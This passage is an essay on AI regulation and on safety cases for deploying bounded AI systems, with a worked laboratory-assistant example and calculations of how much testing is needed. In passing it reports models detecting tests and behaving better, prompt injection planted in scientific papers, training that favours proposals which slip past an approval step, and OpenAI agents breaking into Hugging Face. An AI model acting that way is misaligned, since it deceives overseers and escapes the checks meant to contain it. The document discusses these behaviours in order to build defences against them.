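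But computation is a crude measure of danger. A fairly small model trained on viral sequences could be hazardous and still fall under the cap, and better training methods will let developers get more from the same computation every year. Amodei considered limiting the computation that companies use to improve their models, but he preferred a rule that forbids them to train or deploy a model above a certain capability until they have matching safeguards. This rule targets the danger more directly, but regulators would have to set the capability thresholds and test whether models exceed them.

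Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, without requiring regulators to predict how a system will fail. Amodei would keep ordinary liability in force even for companies that follow the new rules. Liability should work reasonably well for a crash or a stolen database, where victims can identify the company and prove their loss, but it works badly for catastrophes. Amodei fears that a swarm of misaligned agents could soon cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Many developers could not pay that much, and a company has little reason to guard against losses beyond the amount that would bankrupt it.

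Safety standards let regulators act before harm occurs, but someone has to define what counts as safe. For autonomous systems, Aguirre wants developers to state a numerical probability of failure and justify it. He hopes that mathematical proof will eventually supply some of these guarantees. The difficulty of proving the collision-avoidance networks safe suggests that this will take a long time for general models, so a standard that required such proof now would in effect ban them.

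### Enforcement and capture

Competitors that agree to slow down may be breaking the law. UA.News explains that regulators could treat such an agreement as a cartel, and that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Amodei acknowledged in his first essay that some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Legislation would therefore help by penalising a company that loosens its limits and by allowing the others to coordinate in keeping theirs.

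Critics reply that large companies will write the rules to suit themselves. Companies with many lawyers can meet complicated requirements more easily, and Amodei leaves it to regulators to decide which developers are large enough to be covered. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, objects that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who could switch it off. The economist Alex Tabarrok is less worried, because industries usually capture their regulators slowly and in private, while AI policy is now argued in public. An episode in October supports him. After a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting became public and drew criticism, one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise the part about overriding state laws. Amodei now says that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states may exceed.

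Others think his proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI outright. A ban would be easier to understand than a system of thresholds, but courts would need a definition of superintelligence that they could apply before anyone has built it.

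### Rival countries and lost benefits

A national law does not bind foreign companies. If the two firms in the game are in different countries and only one government imposes a penalty, the confined firm earns 4 and its foreign rival earns 13. President Trump has used this argument against strict rules, warning that China could catch up. Amodei also rejects a full pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

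He proposes blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, so that American companies have a larger lead and can be more cautious. The racing model supports part of this reasoning. In the model, the leader's safety is Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead and *e* is the hostility between competitors, and export controls should increase Δ. But if they also make the two countries more hostile, the increase in *e* cancels some of the benefit. The larger lead also helps only if companies use it to improve safety.

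Aguirre argues that a race between the United States and China would only decide which nation superintelligence "gets first". He wants the American government instead to fund controllable AI on the scale of the Apollo programme, including secure chips, verified software and scientific research. His case against racing is persuasive if nobody can control superintelligence, but it gives a government no reason to stop if that government thinks it can.

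Delay also harms people. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Aguirre accepts that some cures will take longer without superintelligence, and he considers this a real loss. But he argues that waiting preserves the option of developing it later, which a catastrophe would remove, and that almost everyone would still enjoy the benefits later. That last claim is too optimistic if the wait is long, because people who die in the meantime would not benefit. The case for waiting therefore depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much of the benefit bounded systems can deliver sooner.

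### "Someone will"

A commenter on Bagiński's essay objected that persuading the leading laboratories would not be enough, because progress would continue until many groups could build powerful unaligned AI, and one of them would do it. The commenter added that a world reasonable enough to settle for bounded AI would not be rushing ahead in the first place.

A little arithmetic shows how serious this is. If 20 groups can build such a system, and each independently has a 5% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

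$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

If each group were five times as careful, the risk of catastrophe would fall to about 18%, which is a great improvement but still far too high.

Bagiński replied that people's view of the risks and benefits depends partly on what kind of AI is available and widely used. If bounded systems already provided most of what people wanted, building an unbounded one would look less attractive. He thought people might be able to bring this about, though he didn't claim it would be easy. He also thought governments could help by requiring every system for a high-risk use to have a specification of its capability limits, safety measures and domain boundary.

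His reply works well for ordinary companies, which respond to profit. In the two-firm game, better bounded products shrink the advantage of loosening, and if that advantage falls below zero, the firms confine their AI even without a penalty for loosening. The reply is much weaker for a group that wants unbounded AI for its own sake, or a government that wants it for military power. Good bounded systems change little for them, and the remaining options are to deny them the necessary computation or to build defences that hold when someone does go ahead. ARIA has chosen to work on defences.

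## What evidence would justify deployment in a high-risk domain

ARIA's defences are meant for a world in which someone else builds unbounded AI. A hospital or laboratory that wants to install a bounded system needs evidence about that system. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power usually organise such evidence into a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of the most capable models could do the same.

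A safety case consists of claims about the system, evidence for them, and an argument that connects the two. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) distinguishes what a test measures from what people need to know. For example, a test might find no harm in 30,000 tasks, but a hospital wants to know whether harm will occur in fewer than one task in 10,000. An argument is needed to get from the test result to that claim.

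How safe a system must be is partly a political question, because it depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a judgement that people tolerate 100 times less risk of death from autonomous vehicles than from human drivers. By that standard, the 275 million miles without a fatality in the RAND calculation would rise to 27.5 billion.

### A safety case for a laboratory assistant

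Bagiński describes an AI laboratory assistant that searches for possible drugs and tests them in glassware or on organoids, small pieces of tissue grown to resemble an organ. It could start a reaction that damages equipment, or optimize so strongly for a good test result that it produces a drug with disastrous effects. He wants a trustworthy outside party, either a person or a program that isn't AI, to assess every experiment before it runs. He gives no stopping rule or acceptable failure rate, so the ones below are invented, as are some other details.

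| | Specification |
|---|---|
| Domain | The assistant reads a stored copy of the scientific literature, proposes compounds, and tests them on cells and organoids in one sealed laboratory, with listed chemicals in small amounts. |
| Forbidden effects | Fire, explosion or toxic release. Making a substance on a hazard list, or a close relative of one. Contacting an outside computer. Giving a compound to an animal or a person. |
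| Approval step | A conventional program checks the chemicals, amounts and temperatures in every proposed experiment. A chemist also reviews any experiment unlike those already run. |
| Stopping rule | A simple controller makes the experiment safe if temperature or pressure leaves its permitted range. One forbidden effect, or two near misses in 1,000 tasks, stops the whole service until an outside reviewer agrees to a restart. |

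Bagiński would let the assistant search the internet, but giving it a stored copy of the literature instead removes one way out of the laboratory. The chemist reviews only unusual experiments, because people who are asked to approve everything stop paying attention, as Anthropic's testers did. The chemist also doesn't see the assistant's reasons for proposing an experiment, which helps if the assistant turns out to be good at persuasion even though Bagiński forbids it.

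To stop safely when a laboratory reaction produces its own heat, the controller has to stop adding chemicals and keep the cooling on. Switching off all the power would also switch off the cooling, which could cause an accident.

The main claim is that, in this laboratory and with this version of the assistant, fewer than one task in 10,000 has a forbidden effect. It rests on smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt to resolve |
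|---|---|---|
| The list of forbidden effects covers the serious hazards | A hazard analysis by chemists from outside the company | Two harmless products may be dangerous together |
| The approval step rejects hazardous experiments | Hundreds of hazardous experiments that testers write and submit | The assistant may propose kinds that the testers never considered |
| The controller contains a reaction that goes wrong | Trials with blocked valves and broken sensors | One faulty sensor may mislead both the controller and the staff |
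| The assistant can't reach outside computers | Inspection of the network, and attempts by capable models to get out | Later maintenance may add a connection |

Bloomfield and Rushby call the doubts in the last column "defeaters". The people making the case must refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

The claim about hazards probably deserves the most scrutiny. Bloomfield and Rushby report that investigators have traced accidents of modern aircraft to the safety requirements themselves, and none to a failure to verify that the system met them. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the possible failure of a single sensor. They criticise guaranteed safe AI, the approach behind ARIA's original programme, on similar grounds, because they think it leaves out hazard analysis and the checking of requirements, or at least takes them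 for granted.

This safety case covers only what happens in the laboratory. A promising compound would still need trials on animals and people, which Bagiński also requires. A stopping rule in the laboratory could not interrupt harm that a drug causes patients years later.

### How many tasks would be enough?

Testers could try to establish the main claim directly by running the whole system. By the rule of three, they would need to run about 30,000 representative tasks without a harmful failure before they could say, with 95% confidence, that the rate of such failures is below 1 in 10,000.

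If one task fails, they need more. When the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing at most one failure in *n* tasks is about

$$e^{-np}(1+np)$$

This equals 5% when *np* is about 4.74, so *n* must be about 47,400. The same method gives the other rows:

| Harmful failures seen | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 77,500 |

The testers have to choose a row before they start. Suppose they plan to stop at 30,000 tasks if there are no failures, but to continue to 47,400 if there is one. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would then pass 7.6% of the time, not 5%, because it gets a second chance. If the developers repair the fault instead, then strictly speaking the count starts again.

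Even a system that causes harm in 1 task in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 tasks without causing harm. At 20 tasks a day, completing them would take about four years.

Testing the layers separately looks much cheaper. Leaving the controller aside as an extra margin, harm requires the assistant to propose a hazardous experiment and the approval step to miss it:

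$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{hazardous}) \times P(\text{missed} \mid \text{hazardous})$$

If both factors are below 1 in 100, the chance of harm is below 1 in 10,000. About 370 tests of each factor without a failure would show this with 95% confidence overall, so about 740 tests could replace the 30,000 needed to test for harm directly.

But the second factor concerns the hazardous experiments that this assistant would propose. If fewer than 1 in 100 of its proposals are hazardous, collecting 370 of them takes at least 37,000 tasks, more than testing the whole system would take. The testers therefore have to write hazardous experiments themselves and assume that the assistant's would be similar. That assumption becomes less reliable if developers reward the assistant for proposals that win approval, since training would then favour any hazardous proposals that the approval step tends to miss.

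The estimate helps to set the stopping rule. Here, a near miss is a hazardous experiment that passed approval and that only the controller contained. If near misses really occur in 1 task in 10,000, the chance of two or more in a given 1,000 tasks is only about 1 in 200. Two near misses in 1,000 tasks would therefore be strong evidence, obtained without anyone having to be hurt, that the approval step is worse than claimed.

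### One failure in a billion hours

Some systems must be far safer than the laboratory assistant. Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a target for critical systems is fewer than one failure per billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would still need about 340 years.

Butler and Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also rejected the obvious workaround of having several teams write separate versions of the software and comparing the results. The reliability calculation would then depend on the versions failing independently, and demonstrating independence at such low failure rates would again take an impossible amount of testing.

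Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose we start with no opinion about a system's failure rate and then watch it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure. The chance that it will run for another *t* hours without one is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After a clean year, the chance of another clean year is only 50%. To be 99% sure that the next 10,000 hours will be clean, we would need 990,000 clean hours first.

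Aircraft makers do not rely on testing alone. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, they use mostly elementary methods, such as code review, applied slowly and at great expense. These methods work because engineers understand how the software works. Nobody understands a large learned model in comparable detail, so its developers have to test it from the outside, and Bloomfield and Rushby think such tests give very low confidence.

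### Why general models weaken the figures

The 30,000 tasks are evidence only about the version that performed them. If the laboratory's tests take four years and the developer replaces the underlying model every few months, the evidence will never catch up. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, point out that agents can also change through their memory and the work people give them, even without an update. Of the 262 papers on validating agents that they classified, only 14 were mainly about whether evidence stays valid over time. (They counted papers and did not assess their quality.)

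Tests may also be shorter than the real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some of the company's staff a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that evaluations before deployment had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access. These failures arose partly because a persistent model has more opportunities to do something unwanted. If the risk is the same at every step, a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 on ten-step tasks becomes about 1 in 100 on thousand-step tasks.

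Like Waymo's miles, the tasks may not be independent. Suppose the testers take 300 experiments and vary the amounts slightly to produce 100 versions of each. If a mistake on one version would recur on the other 99, they have in effect run only 300 tests, and finding no failures rules out only failure rates above 1 in 100.

An average failure rate doesn't measure the risk from attackers, because they don't choose tasks at random. A prompt injection that never appears in ordinary work may succeed every time an attacker plants it in a scientific paper. To cover attackers, the safety case needs evidence about how much effort an attack takes and what the attacker gains.

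A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use. If it detects 90% of the 30,000 test tasks and is always careful in those, only the other 3,000 provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and they support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 at best. The tests it does not detect may also not be typical.

Some faults are too rare to appear in testing but still common enough to matter. The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer makes this point in an online discussion, *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*. A fault that occurs in 1 task in 100,000 has a 74% chance of not appearing in 30,000 tests, but it would occur about ten times in a million tasks.

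Developers could once avoid most of these problems by showing that a model was too weak to do serious damage. The UK's AI Security Institute, in an undated post on safety cases (AISI), considered this enough for the models of the time. When developers can no longer rule out dangerous abilities, the safety case has to rest on the safeguards.

### What can make up for missing tests

Simple safeguards can often be much easier to verify than the AI. Operators monitor a nuclear reactor through a few measurements, such as temperature and pressure, without following everything in the core. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this approach for AI. Engineers define a region in which the system is safe, and a separate guard keeps it there. In the laboratory, if the permitted maximum is 80 degrees, the guard can block the assistant's request to heat a mixture to 200 without evaluating the reason for it.

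The system also needs a safe fallback for when the guard intervenes. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) cites a vehicle-safety standard that requires a system to detect that it has left its operating domain and switch to a safe fallback. A simple backup controller works well for a flask, which needs only cooling.

Adding safeguards usually increases safety, but Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it is hard to say by how much, because the safeguards may not fail independently. A temperature limit and a language model have less in common than two language models do, so their failures should be less correlated.

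Staged release can produce evidence from real work while limiting the harm. Littlewood and Strigini's formula suggests that each stage should include at most a ninth as many tasks as have already been completed without a harmful failure, to keep the chance of any such failure in that stage below 10%. After 30,000 tasks without a harmful failure, the next stage could include about 3,300 more. Doubling the total would take seven stages. This pace is very cautious, and good evidence from other sources would justify larger stages.

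Each stage also needs a way to stop. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a concern. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. The monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covered. By November, OpenAI could stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

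A stopping rule works only if it acts faster than the harm develops. An hour is fast enough for most organoid experiments, which take days, but far too slow for an overheating flask. Even 35 seconds might be too slow for the flask, so the laboratory needs its controller next to the equipment.

Incident reports reveal failures that testers didn't imagine and provide material for new tests. OpenAI built evaluations from the incidents with its long-running model and found that doing better on them led to safer behaviour in use. This works only if the record is complete. OpenAI now recommends storing agents' actions in a log that nobody can alter later, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

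Outside auditors matter because a developer chooses what to test and what to publish. For example, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders can't check OpenAI's published perplexity scores because they come from the company's internal code. According to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026), OpenAI has itself asked Congress to require independent assessment, incident reporting, and evaluations that a model must pass before deployment.

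### What the EU will require

The European Union's AI Act has a category of high-risk systems, but defines them differently from Bagiński. It covers AI that performs a safety function in regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, and a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure.

Providers of these systems must manage risks throughout each system's life, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, and tell the organisations that deploy the system how to use it. They must also make human oversight possible and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before selling a system, they must show that it meets these requirements, and afterwards they must monitor it and report serious incidents.

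Much of this would go into a good safety case. But the Act sets no general maximum failure rate, and providers may assess their own systems for most uses on the list. The Act also exempts AI developed solely for scientific research, so it might not cover Bagiński's laboratory assistant.

The duties were to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The extra time could be useful, since Mirto and colleagues find that regulators have been clearer about what developers of medical AI should demonstrate than engineers have been about how to demonstrate it.

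### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed on 28 September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. Earlier proposals mostly concerned deployment. It makes sense to require the documentation sooner, because OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, before any release.

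OpenAI's guidelines for frontier AI training cover training the model to behave well, containing it and monitoring it. Developers should track how often a model recognises tests and set levels at which they stop the run. They should also use partly trained versions of the model to attack its sandbox. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. The run should pause automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time.

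The veto is a good idea because it takes only one doubtful reviewer. But the reviewers all work for the company, and some manage the research that a veto would delay. OpenAI would hold those managers accountable for incidents when it reviews their performance, which helps, though they presumably also get credit for successful models.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The September guidelines also didn't cover deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company has now introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee these decisions. The committee is somewhat removed from the managers running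 the project, but its oversight is not an outside audit.

### Do safety cases become paperwork?

Critics worry that a team told to argue that its system is safe will find an argument whether or not the system is safe. This problem of motivated reasoning comes up in the online discussion that quotes Clymer.

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, even though the aircraft had a safety case. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, concluded that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. They missed the design flaws that led to the fire.

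AI developers could easily repeat this mistake. A company with a model ready to release has much stronger reasons to want a favourable answer than the Nimrod's engineers had, and a general model can produce hundreds of pages of plausible argument in an afternoon.

Bloomfield and Rushby call complacency and confirmation bias the primary hazards in arguing that a system is safe. Their remedy is to have people argue the other side. Reviewers raise objections, called defeaters, which stay on record after they are answered, and can write a full case that the system is unsafe. They also ask how likely each piece of evidence would be if the system were dangerous. A week of failed attacks by inexperienced testers would be likely whether or not the system was dangerous, so it should count for little.

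Other engineers want to improve the AI industry's version of safety cases. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, call for an argument about the whole system, not just the model. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, want to rethink the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI with help from industries that have long used them. Clymer expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking among the researchers who write the cases, which is lost if they leave the writing to a compliance department or a language model.

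These replies show how to write an honest safety case, but they don't give a company a reason to write one. Outside reviewers who can refuse approval would help more than a better template, and so would commitments that outsiders can check. If the laboratory assistant has two near misses in 1,000 tasks and the company is still running it the next morning, the safety case did not constrain the company.
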